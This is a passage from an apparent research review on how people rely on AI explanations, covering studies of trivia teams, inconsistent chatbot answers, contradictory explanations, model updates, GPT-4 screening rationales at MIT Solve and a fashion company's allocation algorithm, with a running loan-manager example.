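In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), the helpful explanations pointed to evidence that people could see for themselves. The study followed 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams, each with two AI teammates. On some questions, the team first agreed on its own answer, then saw both AI answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then chose a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%.

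Gor and colleagues found that players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. In one round, one of two AI teammates agreed with the players' answer with 95% confidence, while the other gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players preferred the second teammate's explanation because it cited the text of the question, so they switched, and their new answer was right.

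Reliance errors were rare overall. Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.9% of their chances to replace a wrong answer with a right one from the AI, and gave up a right answer for a wrong one 1.7% of the time. But when one AI teammate agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team rejected the other AI teammate's right answer 64.5% of the time.

This study was observational, so it can't show that the citations caused the better decisions. Explanations with citations may have come from better AI systems or accompanied easier questions. Recordings of the players' discussions also suggest that explanations had a limited role. When teams revised an answer, they gave agreement between the AIs as the reason in 54.8% of cases, their own knowledge in 35.0% and an explanation in only 4.4%.

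Even these experts used surface features. Gor and colleagues analysed 57 features of the explanations and found that coherent reasoning was one of the better signs that an AI answer was right, while quotations were one of the better predictors of which explanation players chose. Use of evidence from the question was among the best predictors of both correctness and players' choices. A shortcut can therefore work well if people look for a feature that is more common in right answers than in wrong ones. Fluency is a poor guide because language models write fluently whether their answers are right or wrong.

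### When checking is worthwhile

These results are easier to reconcile if people check an explanation only when they expect the check to be worth the effort. Leaving aside the risk that a check wrongly casts doubt on good advice, it is worthwhile when

chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × loss avoided > cost of the check.

Suppose a lending system recommends approving a loan, the recommendation has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a bad loan would lose the bank £3,000. The explanation given is that the applicant has missed no payments in three years. A manager can check this against the credit record in half an hour, which costs £20. If the check would reveal half of the wrong recommendations, it saves an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × £3,000, or £300. But if the explanation is only a "strong overall profile", she has nothing specific to look up, so her chance of finding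 an error is close to zero and the check isn't worth £20. She may also skip a worthwhile check because it takes up her own time, while the money saved is the bank's.

People who know the subject are more likely to find an error when they check. A physician can recognise that an uneven mole is sometimes harmless, while a lay person may take the unevenness as confirmation. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, however, participants who could not solve a problem judged the answer correctly 46.7% of the time without an explanation and 51–59% with one. Those who already knew the answer did best without an explanation. Some of these groups were small, but the pattern is the opposite of what one would expect if explanations helped only experts.

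Expertise can also lead people to reject good advice. In the trivia tournaments, some of the strongest teams relied too little on the AI and some weaker ones relied too much. Similarly, a loan officer with 20 years of experience might spot more errors in an explanation than a trainee but also dismiss more good recommendations.

Checking an explanation took much more effort in some experiments than in others. Trivia players could compare a quotation with the question in seconds, while the people judging exam answers would have had to work through a difficult physics problem. A longer explanation is easy to read, but checking each step may take as long as making the decision without help.

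An explanation's content also limits what the manager can learn by checking it. She can confirm that an applicant has £18,000 of debt, but not that the debt led the system to recommend refusal. If the explanation cites the debt in one run and the applicant's short time in the job in another, and both facts are true, a careful manager would accept whichever explanation she saw.

### Unstable explanations seen one at a time

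In these experiments, the researchers varied whether an explanation appeared, how long it was or what kind of argument it used. None of them compared a system that gives stable explanations with one that gives unstable explanations, so the results can't show that instability itself causes overreliance. A manager who sees only one explanation of a refusal can't react to a different one from another run.

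A decision-maker who sees only one persuasive explanation could rely too much on a wrong recommendation because she doesn't know that another run would have given a different reason. If the system's explanations change more often when its recommendations are wrong, seeing the change would give her a reason to look more closely. A stable explanation of the same wrong recommendation could mislead her just as much if it were equally persuasive.

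Explanations from different runs could also differ in how persuasive they are. Differences in length are unlikely to matter much. Wang and Wang found that length varied little between runs, whereas the long GPT-3.5 explanations that Steyvers and colleagues tested were more than three times as long as the short ones. Differences in expressed certainty might matter more. If one manager reads that an applicant is "clearly unsuitable" and another reads "possibly unsuitable", they could reach different decisions about the same person.

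A manager who handles many applications might eventually notice the instability without running any of them twice. If the system refuses two applicants with similar debts and employment histories, but gives debt as the reason for one and employment history for the other, she may start to wonder why.

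## What people do when they see the explanation change

When the reasons for a refusal change, the lending manager may start to doubt the system or become surer of the refusal. An experimenter could find out which reaction is more common by showing people the same cases twice, keeping the recommendations the same and changing the reasons for only some participants. The experiment would need both right and wrong recommendations to measure underreliance and overreliance separately. None of the closest experiments used this design. Researchers instead changed the answer along with the reasons, studied explanations that contradicted themselves, changed the reasons after announcing a new version of the system, compared several advisors, or varied the style of the replies.

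### When the answer changes as well

A language model can vary its answer, its reasons or only its wording. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, sorted these differences into types. They put 20 questions to ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) and examined 60 pairs of responses. In some pairs, ChatGPT had answered the same question twice. In others, the researchers had reworded the question or asked whether the first answer was correct. They found five types of inconsistency, illustrated here with invented loan examples:

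| Type | What differs | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main answer | The answer and its supporting details | Refuse: high debt | Approve: steady income |
| Detail volume | The number of details | Refuse: high debt | Refuse: high debt, low savings, short time in job |
| Detail content | The details themselves | Refuse: high debt | Refuse: short time in job |
| Detail expansion | How fully the response covers the same details | Refuse: high debt | Refuse: high debt, at £18,000 on an income of £30,000 |
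| Paraphrasing | The wording | Refuse: existing debt | Refuse: current borrowing |

The lending manager saw an inconsistency in detail content. Lee and colleagues identified this type but did not test how people react to it. They tested changes in the main answer because they expected these to affect people's view of the AI most, and paraphrasing because it was the most common type.

The experiment asked 252 people in the UK and the US one question: which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science? Participants gave their own answer, then read one, two or three short passages from an AI assistant. Some passages named the United Kingdom, the correct answer, and others named Germany. The supporting details changed with the answer, so a passage that named Germany described German universities. Finally, participants answered three questions about what they had read and rated the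 AI's capability from 1 to 7.

Conflicting passages lowered the capability ratings by 0.16 standard deviations, after adjustment for factors such as how many of the passages were correct (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.23). They also raised comprehension scores by 0.13 standard deviations after adjustment, although the unadjusted averages were similar. The gain appeared among people who read two passages but not among those who read three. Several participants said the conflict made them read more carefully. However, the score doesn't measure only careful reading, because one of the three questions asked for the country itself and people did better when more of the passages were correct.

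Lee and colleagues also counted how many people gave up their first answer for the AI's. When three passages conflicted, they treated the majority answer as the AI's answer. Adding up their figures for all the groups with consistent passages gives this comparison:

| Passages | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
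| Three passages, one of which disagreed | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Conflict reduced switching to the AI's answer by about 25 percentage points, whether the AI was right or wrong. Overreliance therefore fell and underreliance rose by similar amounts, and people became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The groups were small, and the final answer also tested reading comprehension, so some participants may have reported what the passages said without believing it.

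When the system is usually right, switching to its answer less often leads to more wrong decisions. If people disagreed with it on 100 yes/no cases and it was right in 80, switching in 25 fewer cases would lose them 20 correct decisions and gain them 5.

Some caution is reasonable when answers conflict, though. Suppose there are two possible answers, each run has a 70% chance of being right, and the errors in different runs are independent. The chance that three runs are all right is 0.7³, or 0.343, and the chance that they are all wrong is 0.3³, or 0.027. A unanimous answer is therefore right 93% of the time. For a two-to-one split, the chances are

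- majority right: 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441
- majority wrong: 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.189

so the majority is right 70% of the time, exactly as often as a single run. Someone who would be right less than 70% of the time on her own should still follow it. In practice, runs of the same model tend to share errors, so a unanimous answer deserves less confidence than 93%.

When only the reasons change, every run still produces the same recommendation, so this calculation gives the manager no cause to rely on that recommendation less.

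Participants who saw a conflict had to choose between the passages. Some followed the majority, while others chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, or the one that matched what they already believed. Most said the conflict showed that the AI lacked understanding, but some were still impressed by its arguments. One wrote that "the reasoning behind it seemed sound" even though the passages reached no single conclusion. Seeing more than one explanation therefore doesn't stop people from judging explanations by how well they read.

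### When people ask the same question again

A repeated answer can reassure people. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to answer three questions each. The participants then returned to the same questions with suggested follow-up requests, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT it was wrong.

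In the second round, participants changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases, fell in 8 and stayed the same in 20. Their reasons for feeling more confident included sources they had checked, extra information and seeing ChatGPT give the same answer more than once. One reason they gave for feeling less confident was that ChatGPT had changed its answer.

The sample is tiny, and the reasons are self-reported. But the result makes it plausible that a manager who runs an application through the system twice will become more confident because it recommended refusal both times. Her confidence could be misplaced, since a system can repeat the same mistake in every run, as GPT-5.2 did in Riasat's gene-selection task.

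Some participants used inconsistencies well. One asked whether Tesla had introduced its first car before or after the founding of Dropbox. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant noticed, asked about individual facts in three more exchanges and reached the right answer. A changed date is easy to investigate because at most one of the dates can be right. If an explanation changes from debt to job history, the manager can't start by checking which fact is wrong, because both may be in the application.

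### When an explanation contradicts itself

Kim and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with 308 adults in the United States. Each participant answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. The questions were difficult enough that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered each one correctly. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses using the AI services ChatGPT and Perplexity. Each answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. Participants never learned whether Theta was right.

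| What accompanied Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations without sources raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, even though participants opened the sources only about a quarter of the time. Participants accepted wrong answers unusually often, probably because the wrong answers to the chosen questions were often more plausible than the right ones.

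Three of the 12 explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves, which the researchers had not planned. They had asked ChatGPT to explain why a wrong answer was correct, and in these cases it included facts that showed the opposite. According to one explanation, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Another described skin as containing a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for the lungs. The third described the platypus as the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, then mentioned the echidna as another.

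Participants accepted 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanations were consistent and 69.7% when they were contradictory (p = 0.002). They rated contradictory explanations slightly lower as justifications, at 5.13 out of 7 compared with 5.59 for consistent ones. In written comments, 19 participants said they had disagreed with Theta when its responses were contradictory.

Participants accepted about 73% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, averaging the cases with and without sources. Contradictory explanations brought acceptance back to roughly that level, and the remaining gap of about 3 points could easily be chance. The contradictions may have cancelled the persuasive effect of an explanation without making people more sceptical than they would have been with no explanation.

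The contradictions may not account for the entire difference of 13.6 points. They occurred in the explanations for three questions, and Kim and colleagues did not compare consistent and contradictory explanations for the same wrong answer. If people found the wrong answers to those three questions easier to doubt anyway, the comparison would overstate the effect.

A contradiction of this sort also helps readers correct the mistake. Anyone who noticed the two percentages for water could see that the lungs contain more. A second reason that is compatible with the first doesn't help the lending manager in this way. Her situation would be closer to the experiment if the explanation listed three missed payments in one run and none in another. She would then know that one of them was wrong, and could check the application to see which.

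Participants accepted Theta's answer seven times out of ten, even with the evidence against it in front of them. They saw both statements in one short paragraph, whereas someone comparing two runs must remember the first explanation or keep a copy. Kim and colleagues also note that contradictions may have little effect in long, complex or technical texts, because readers would find them harder to detect.

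None of the 12 explanations of right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions cause underreliance. Suppose a system rightly recommends refusing a loan but states the applicant's debt as £18,000 in one sentence and £8,000 in the next. A manager who concludes from the error that the system is generally unreliable might approve the loan and lose money. The fall in acceptance that protected participants from wrong answers could be harmful in such cases.

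### When the recommendation stays the same and the reasons change

In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) kept an AI model's recommendations constant but changed its explanations. Online workers in the United States judged 15 cases with the model's help. The researchers then announced an update to the model, asked the workers to wait for it to finish, and gave them 15 new cases.

For each case, participants made their own prediction, saw the model's prediction with the two factors that had contributed most to it, and then made a final decision. SHAP supplied the factors. After the update, all participants saw the same cases and the same predictions, but the explanations depended on their group. The researchers measured how far the updated explanations matched those that the old model would have given:

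agreement = number of factors in both top-two lists ÷ 2.

In the first experiment, participants predicted whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject few people know well. One group saw explanations that stayed the same (average agreement 1.0), a second saw explanations with an average agreement of 0.6, and a third saw explanations that changed almost completely (0.1). The analysis covered 361 people.

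Participants whose explanations had changed perceived slightly more change than the others, by about 0.2 standard deviations. For the group with almost completely new factors, the confidence interval included zero, so even this effect is uncertain. Wang and Yin found no reliable differences between the groups in how often people followed the model, how much they said they trusted it or how satisfied they were with it.

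They then repeated the experiment with loan applications, because most people have some idea of what makes a borrower risky. In a pilot study, 184 people judged which facts help to predict default. They considered the loan amount, income and credit score the most relevant. The applicant's state of residence, the month of the loan and the month in which the applicant had opened their first credit account came last. The researchers used these opinions to change the explanations in opposite directions:

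| Version of the loan task | Factors cited before the update | Factors that replaced them in the changed explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations became more plausible | State of residence, month of loan, month of first credit account | Factors that people considered relevant |
| Explanations became less plausible | Credit score, income, loan amount | Factors that people considered irrelevant |

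In the first version, for example, the old model might predict that an applicant would repay because they lived in California and had opened their first credit account in August. After the update, some participants saw predictions supported by facts such as income. In each version, the explanations again stayed the same for one group, usually shared one factor with the old ones for another, and shared almost none for a third.

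The change again had no reliable effect on how often people followed the model. But their trust ratings and satisfaction rose when the new explanations fit better with what they already believed about lending, and fell when the fit was worse.

Everyone received the same recommendations, so trust changed although the advice was no better or worse. A bank that surveyed its managers after an update could easily misread a similar change in trust. If the model still relied on the applicant's state of residence, an unfaithful explanation about income might raise the managers' trust while hiding that reliance.

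Overreliance and underreliance could also have changed even though people followed the model about as often. Wang and Yin measured the share of all predictions that people followed, without separating right predictions from wrong ones. In the mushroom task, the updated model was right in 12 of the 15 cases. A participant who accepted 10 of the 12 right predictions and 1 of the 3 wrong ones would have followed the model 11 times. So would a participant who accepted 9 right predictions and 2 wrong ones, although the second participant would have made two fewer correct decisions. With only three wrong predictions per person, the experiment was also poorly suited to detecting changes in overreliance.

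### Why a rerun differs from an announced update

An update can explain the change without suggesting that the model is faulty. If the bank has installed a new model, the manager can expect it to use different factors, and she may even take the new reasons as a sign that the model has improved. Wang and Yin found some support for this among the 98 participants in the mushroom experiment who had correctly learned how the old model made its predictions. The more these participants thought the explanations had changed, the more accurate they believed the updated model to be, and those who believed it was more accurate tended to increase their trust and reliance.

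This link didn't raise trust or reliance overall, and the researchers suggest that an opposing effect may have cancelled it out. Part of the link is also only a correlation. People who already liked the updated model might have rated both its accuracy and its trustworthiness more highly.

When the manager reruns an application, nobody has told her about a new model, so she has to work out for herself why the explanation changed. Participants in the Nobel Prize experiment did the same, and some thought the AI had become confused or had found conflicting information. Lee and colleagues point out that these accounts overlook the role of chance in generating the text. A manager who thinks the system is confused may reject its recommendation. If she knows that it normally picks one of several possible reasons by chance, she may see nothing unusual in the change.

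The manager's reaction may also depend on what she thinks an explanation is. In the think-aloud study by Kim and colleagues, nine of the 16 participants thought that ChatGPT's explanations described, at least to some extent, how it had reached its answers. Others, mostly people who knew more about language models, saw them as arguments written to support an answer. If the manager holds the first view, she might infer from two different reasons that the system made the decision in two different ways. If she holds the second, she can treat the reasons as two arguments for refusal and judge each on its merits.

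An update also replaces the old reasons, whereas reasons from two runs of the same system have equal standing. The manager can't assume the more recent one is better, and a third run might give yet another. With no announced improvement to reassure her, a rerun might damage her trust more than an update does. But she can also add the two reasons together, which would make little sense if a new model had replaced the one that gave the first, so a rerun might instead make the case for refusal seem stronger to her. Wang and Yin's experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

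Their participants also didn't see the same case before and after the update, so they could detect a change only by remembering which factors the old model had used for similar cases. The lending manager has two different reasons for refusing the same applicant, which makes the change much harder to overlook.

### Two reasons for the same advice, side by side

The experiment in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* showed people the same advice for the same case with different reasons, though from separate advisors. 121 people in the UK and the US completed a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three chatbots. They chose which chatbot they would want to ask about a similar decision.

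The researchers used the questionnaire to tailor the replies. Suppose a participant valued caring for others above achievement, and the dilemma was whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. The chatbots would reply like this:

| Advice | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the party | Being there shows that you care about your friend | 31% |
| Go to the party | Going will strengthen your reputation | 29% |
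| Stay at home | Caring for your friend also means not overextending yourself | 40% |

The first two chatbots always gave the same advice for different reasons. Participants showed no clear preference for the one whose reasons matched their values. Its advantage in how often they chose it was only 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3.7 to 7.2).

This seems to differ from the loan experiments, where ratings of trust rose when the reasons fitted people's beliefs, but those beliefs were about facts. Most people would find it absurd to predict default from the month someone opened their first credit account, whereas both reasons for going to the party make sense, even to someone who cares more about friendship than reputation. The two reasons for refusing the loan, debt and a short time in the job, are more like the reasons for going to the party because both are sensible things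 to consider.

Participants also considered using the chatbots for new tasks, such as screening job candidates or replying to a hostile public comment. They could consult a chatbot, let it draft a message that they would review, or let it act for them. They could also turn all three down. The preference for matching reasons, measured between the two chatbots that gave the same advice, was still uncertain:

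| Role | Advantage of the chatbot with matching reasons, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval | Participants chose no chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult it | 7.7 | −1.6 to 17.0 | 12% |
| Let it draft | 5.9 | −5.3 to 17.3 | 27% |
| Let it act | −1.0 | −12.8 to 11.1 | 38% |

The intervals are wide, so a substantial preference could have gone undetected, especially when people wanted advice. The drafting task also used different situations from the other two tasks, so its figures aren't directly comparable with theirs.

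When participants chose which chatbot to ask, they most often picked the one that gave the opposite advice for reasons they valued. The researchers suggest that people sometimes want an alternative to consider, not only confirmation. This preference disappeared when participants chose chatbots for the new tasks. A manager might welcome a second opinion while she is still considering an application, but want one clear reason by the time she has to sign the refusal.

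The study doesn't show whether varied reasons make people follow advice. Participants chose between chatbots and never had to accept or reject a recommendation, and the dilemmas had no correct answers, so the researchers couldn't measure overreliance or underreliance. The chatbots also had different names, and each argued consistently. Two advisors may give different reasons because they have different priorities, but a manager has less reason to expect priorities to change when one system assesses the same application twice.

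### Changes that people miss or mistake

A changed reason can affect the manager only if she notices it, and she may mistake a change of style for a change in the reasons. Srinivasaprasad, Kanbur and Duffy (2026), in *User Perception of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning*, varied the style of an assistant's replies. Thirty-one graduate students answered 16 verbal reasoning questions with help from what they believed was an AI chatbot, but the researchers were sending replies they had written in advance. Each student received four replies in each of four styles: short bullet points with symbols, explanations of four or five paragraphs, badly organised lists, and vague hints without a definite answer.

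Afterwards, the students rated how often they had noticed inconsistencies, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). The average rating was 1.97, even though the replies had ranged from bullet points to several paragraphs. Students who reported noticing more inconsistency also reported more damage to their trust, with a correlation of 0.617.

The wording of the survey could account for some of this correlation. Students had to say whether "inconsistencies in the AI's responses" had affected their trust, and those who had noticed none had little reason to report any damage. Every student saw all four styles, so no group received consistent replies for comparison. The vague hints also differed from the other replies in how much help they gave. When students chose from a list of things that had affected their understanding, 86% of those who responded selected badly organised replies and 48% selected inconsistent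 ones.

Neither noticing inconsistency nor losing trust correlated significantly with the share of questions that students answered correctly, which averaged 74%. Srinivasaprasad and colleagues conclude that inconsistency threatens trust more than performance, and warn that people may abandon useful tools. But a sample of 31 could easily miss a moderate correlation. The researchers also didn't report how often students followed right or wrong suggestions, or whether any stopped using the chatbot, so they found no direct evidence of underreliance.

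The low rating, together with the small difference in perceived change in the mushroom experiment, suggests that people often overlook variation spread across different cases. Right after seeing 15 cases with the old model, only 98 of the 361 mushroom participants correctly answered all three questions about how it made its predictions. A manager who doesn't remember which reasons the system usually gives can't tell when it gives unusual ones.

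People may also be more attentive in experiments than at work. Participants opened sources in 64% of cases when Kim and colleagues watched them and asked them to think aloud, compared with 26% in the online experiment. The tasks differed, so observation may not explain the whole gap. Still, a manager working through a pile of applications may compare explanations less carefully than someone a researcher is watching.

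Explanations of the same prediction can also differ in form. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) compares highlighted words, written explanations and step-by-step reasoning, although the thesis does not study how people react to reruns. Lending software could similarly highlight an applicant's debt on the form and discuss their job history in the text beside it. The manager might conclude that the system had changed its reasoning, even though it had run only once. The highlights could show which input most influenced the output, while the text gave an argument for refusal.

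## Evidence from managers and professional evaluators

Most of the evidence on how people react to explanations comes from online workers and students, whose jobs did not depend on their decisions. Two field experiments tested explanations inside organisations and included employees. At MIT Solve, which funds social entrepreneurs, written rationales made people follow an AI system's recommendations more often. At a fashion company, employees followed an algorithm less often when they could see how it worked. Neither experiment compared stable explanations with unstable ones, so any conclusion about instability is an inference.

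### Screening projects at MIT Solve

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a 2024 draft, tested GPT-4, which is now several generations old, as an aid to the first screening of applications to MIT Solve's competitions. MIT Solve received more than 2,200 applications in 2024. Its staff reject about half at the first screening, and outside judges assess the rest.

For the experiment, the researchers randomly chose 48 of the 531 entries to a competition on health equity. To pass, a submission had to be complete and intelligible, have at least a prototype, address the competition's question, use technology, and be good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. Solve's screeners regard the first and last of these five criteria as subjective and the other three as objective.

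For each criterion, GPT-4 wrote a rationale of about 200 words and estimated, as a percentage, how likely the submission was to meet it. The researchers counted anything below 75% as a fail. They chose this threshold, which they call somewhat arbitrary, because Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the submissions. GPT-4 recommended passing 20 of the 48.

The 228 participants made 3,002 decisions. Each of them worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with GPT-4's recommendations alone, or with its recommendations and rationales. They could always read the full submission, but a timer gave them two and a half minutes for each one. The table shows how often their decisions matched GPT-4's recommendation:

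| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation alone | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on an objective criterion | 59% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Fail on a subjective criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| **All submissions** | 54% | 73% | 75% |

The "no AI" column shows how often people happened to agree with recommendations they hadn't seen. Seeing a recommendation raised agreement by about 20 percentage points overall. Adding the rationale made a clear difference only when GPT-4 recommended rejection on a subjective criterion. In those cases, agreement rose by a further 12 points (p = 0.006).

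A screener may not need a rationale to tell whether a project has a prototype, because she can check for herself. But whether a project is "good enough" is a matter of opinion, and a well-written argument against it may persuade a screener who has no firm view. This fits the idea that people take fluent text as a sign of competence, though the experiment didn't vary how fluent the rationales were.

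Mouse-click records, which covered everyone except Solve's own staff, offer some further evidence. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on a subjective criterion without giving a rationale, people who clicked more were more likely to agree with it than the pattern without AI would predict. Lane and colleagues suggest that these people were looking for the missing reason, and that a rationale removes the need to look. When GPT-4 gave a rationale for rejecting a submission on an objective criterion, people who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. But participants chose how much to click, and someone who already disagreed with GPT-4 may have clicked more to find support. The disagreement would then have caused the extra clicks, rather than the other way round.

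### Who the evaluators were

Only 20 of the 228 participants were Solve staff. Another 52 were reviewers for Solve or had some other connection with it. The rest were 113 business undergraduates at the University of Washington and 43 students and recent graduates from an international leadership programme. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a press report on a later version of the study, describes all 228 as experienced evaluators, but the 2024 draft contradicts this.

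Lane and colleagues compared the 72 people connected with Solve, whom they call experts, with the 156 others. The recommendations and rationales had similar effects on both groups overall. The main difference was that a GPT-4 recommendation to pass, when given with a rationale, raised the pass rate among non-experts but had little effect on experts.

This seems to conflict with Columbia DBMI's report that explanations are less persuasive to people with clinical training, but the two studies use different kinds of expert. A physician can use knowledge of skin disease to refute a rationale. In the Solve experiment, people counted as experts if they were connected with the organisation, and a sponsor or reviewer may know no more than a student about whether a particular health project is sound.

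### How the researchers' conclusions changed

The 2024 draft focused mainly on how often people followed the recommendations. Lane and colleagues warned that rationales could lead people to accept advice uncritically, but also thought that a rationale that conflicted with someone's first impression might make that person think harder. In a supplementary analysis, they compared the decisions with quality ratings by outside judges. People who saw only the recommendation chose better submissions than people in either of the other two conditions.

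*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a conference paper on the same 3,002 decisions, focuses more on quality. Both groups with AI did better than people working alone, but adding rationales to the recommendations brought no further improvement. There were also signs that rationales might lead people to reject unconventional projects with high potential.

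According to Wright, the 2026 version concludes that recommendations alone improved decisions and that rationales did not, even though people complied more when given rationales. People given rationales less often noticed that a recommendation was wrong and rejected it, which the researchers call a "productive override". The paper's explanation is that rationales work by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

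The three versions differ on whether people given rationales did better than people without any AI. The 2025 paper reports that they did, while the other two report an improvement only for people given recommendations alone. In all three versions, adding a rationale to a recommendation did not improve decisions.

### What counted as a correct decision

Because nobody knows which of the 48 projects would have succeeded, the 2026 version compares participants' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. The panel had four experts, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article on the study by the consultancy Okoone. Rationales substantially increased false negatives, which are submissions that a participant rejected but the panel would have advanced. Okoone adds that rationales reduced the opposite error of advancing submissions that the panel would have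 rejected.

The study counts it as overreliance when a participant follows a recommendation that the panel disagrees with. This measure is less reliable than one based on a known outcome, such as a loan default, because the four experts can be wrong and others might have judged a subjective criterion differently. Hullman and colleagues (2025) argue that a decision problem is well defined only if researchers can identify the best response to the information participants received. If the panel had more information than the screeners, or more than their two and a half minutes, a screener could make the best decision available to her and still be counted as wrong.

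The seriousness of the extra rejections also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If Solve advances a weak project, an outside judge wastes some time on it but can still reject it. If Solve rejects a strong one, the project is out of the competition. For every 100 submissions that GPT-4 recommended rejecting on subjective grounds, rationales led to about 12 more rejections. Suppose that rejecting a strong project does three times as much harm as advancing a weak one. If eight of the 12 rejections were right and four were wrong, the rationales would have increased the number of correct decisions, but the four mistakes would have done more harm than the eight correct rejections prevented. At least nine of the 12 would have to be right to avoid net harm.

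A fraud team might rather investigate too many payments than too few, so an explanation that makes its staff more cautious could be useful even if it doesn't improve their accuracy.

### One fixed rationale for everyone

Lane and colleagues point out that GPT-4 can produce different evaluations, percentages and reasons when it assesses the same submission again. In their experiment, everyone who saw advice on a submission saw the same prepared output, so the results show how people respond to a rationale that doesn't change.

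A live version of the system could have changed its recommendations as well as its reasons. A submission that scored 77% on a criterion in one run and 73% in the next would go from pass to fail. Suppose a sound submission has a 95% chance of clearing the threshold on each of the five criteria in any run, and the results are independent. It would clear all five in 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of runs. In the other 23%, the system would recommend rejection, possibly because of a different criterion each time.

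The 2025 paper found that people agreed with GPT-4 more when its rationales were persuasive and when they were consistent across the five criteria. The researchers suggest that people treat a coherent story as a sign that the recommendation is right. If so, a second run that contradicted the first might reduce agreement, while one that raised a different but compatible objection might increase it. This is an inference from consistency within one set of rationales, as the experiment did not test consistency between runs.

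### Allocating stock at a fashion company

Employees at a large multinational fashion company rejected more of an algorithm's recommendations when they could see how it reached them. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports this result from a field experiment with staff who decide how many of each product to send to each store. They received recommendations from two algorithms, only one of which was interpretable in this way.

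The two algorithms performed about equally well. But when employees felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted more of the uninterpretable algorithm's recommendations and made better allocations with it. They underrelied on the interpretable one, too often replacing a good recommendation with a worse decision of their own.

DeStefano and colleagues then interviewed people at the company to find out why. They call one cause "overconfident troubleshooting", in which people reject a recommendation because they overestimate how well they understand a complex process. Suppose an algorithm recommends sending ten handbags to a store because that is the average of its last four weeks' sales: 8, 10, 9 and 13. An employee who sees only the recommendation has no calculation to correct, but one who can see the weekly sales may notice the 13, decide that demand is rising and send 13 bags. If the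 13 was a chance result and the store sells only ten, three bags will be left on the shelf.

The other part of DeStefano and colleagues' explanation is "social proofing", their term for involving respected peers in developing and testing an algorithm. They say that people who feel uncertain may accept advice they can't inspect if others with the same knowledge and experience helped develop or test the algorithm. Brown, writing about the study for the MIT Sloan School of Management, similarly stresses that people's view of a recommendation depends on what they know about how the model was created as well as how it works.

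### Why explanations had opposite effects

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the opposite results:

| | MIT Solve | Fashion company |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | A rationale added to the same recommendation | An interpretable or an uninterpretable algorithm |
| Decision | Pass or reject a project | How many items to send to a store |
| Decision-makers | 20 staff, 52 reviewers and affiliates, 156 students and recent graduates | Employees who allocate stock |
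| Effect of more explanation on reliance | More recommendations followed | Fewer recommendations followed |
| Effect on decisions | No better than with the recommendation alone | Worse |

"Explanation" means something different in each column. GPT-4's rationales were arguments about the project, not reliable evidence of how GPT-4 had worked. Screeners could only agree or disagree with the argument, whereas the fashion company's employees could inspect a mechanism and object to a specific step in it.

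The employees also knew more about the task, which gave them more grounds to object. Someone who allocates stock every week has her own ideas about which stores sell what, and may have seen similar calculations go wrong. Most of the people at Solve were seeing a project for the first time and had two and a half minutes to judge it. Wang and Yin's loan tasks are consistent with this, since people's trust rose or fell depending on whether the reasons matched their existing beliefs about lending. People with stronger prior beliefs have more chances to find a mismatch.

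Whether a decision allows small adjustments may matter too. An employee who thinks a recommendation of 10 is roughly right can send 11, whereas a screener must either accept or reverse a rejection. Small adjustments are easy to justify, but their costs can add up over many stores.

The comparison is also less certain because Lane and colleagues kept the recommendations the same and changed only what came with them, while the fashion company changed the algorithm itself. Its employees may therefore have seen different numbers. Even when two algorithms are equally accurate on average, one can give numbers that look more sensible to experienced staff. Some of the difference in acceptance could therefore come from the recommendations themselves rather than from employees' ability to see how they were produced.

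Like the screeners, the lending manager reads a persuasive argument about a case that is new to her, but she also has years of experience to compare it with, as the employees do. If she sees one explanation per case, its effect may depend on which reason the run produces. She might accept "too much debt" at once but dispute "only four months in the job" because she has known many reliable borrowers who had just changed jobs. An unstable system could then cause overreliance in one run and underreliance in another, with the same manager and the same recommendation, though neither experiment tested this.

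### People who choose not to see the explanation

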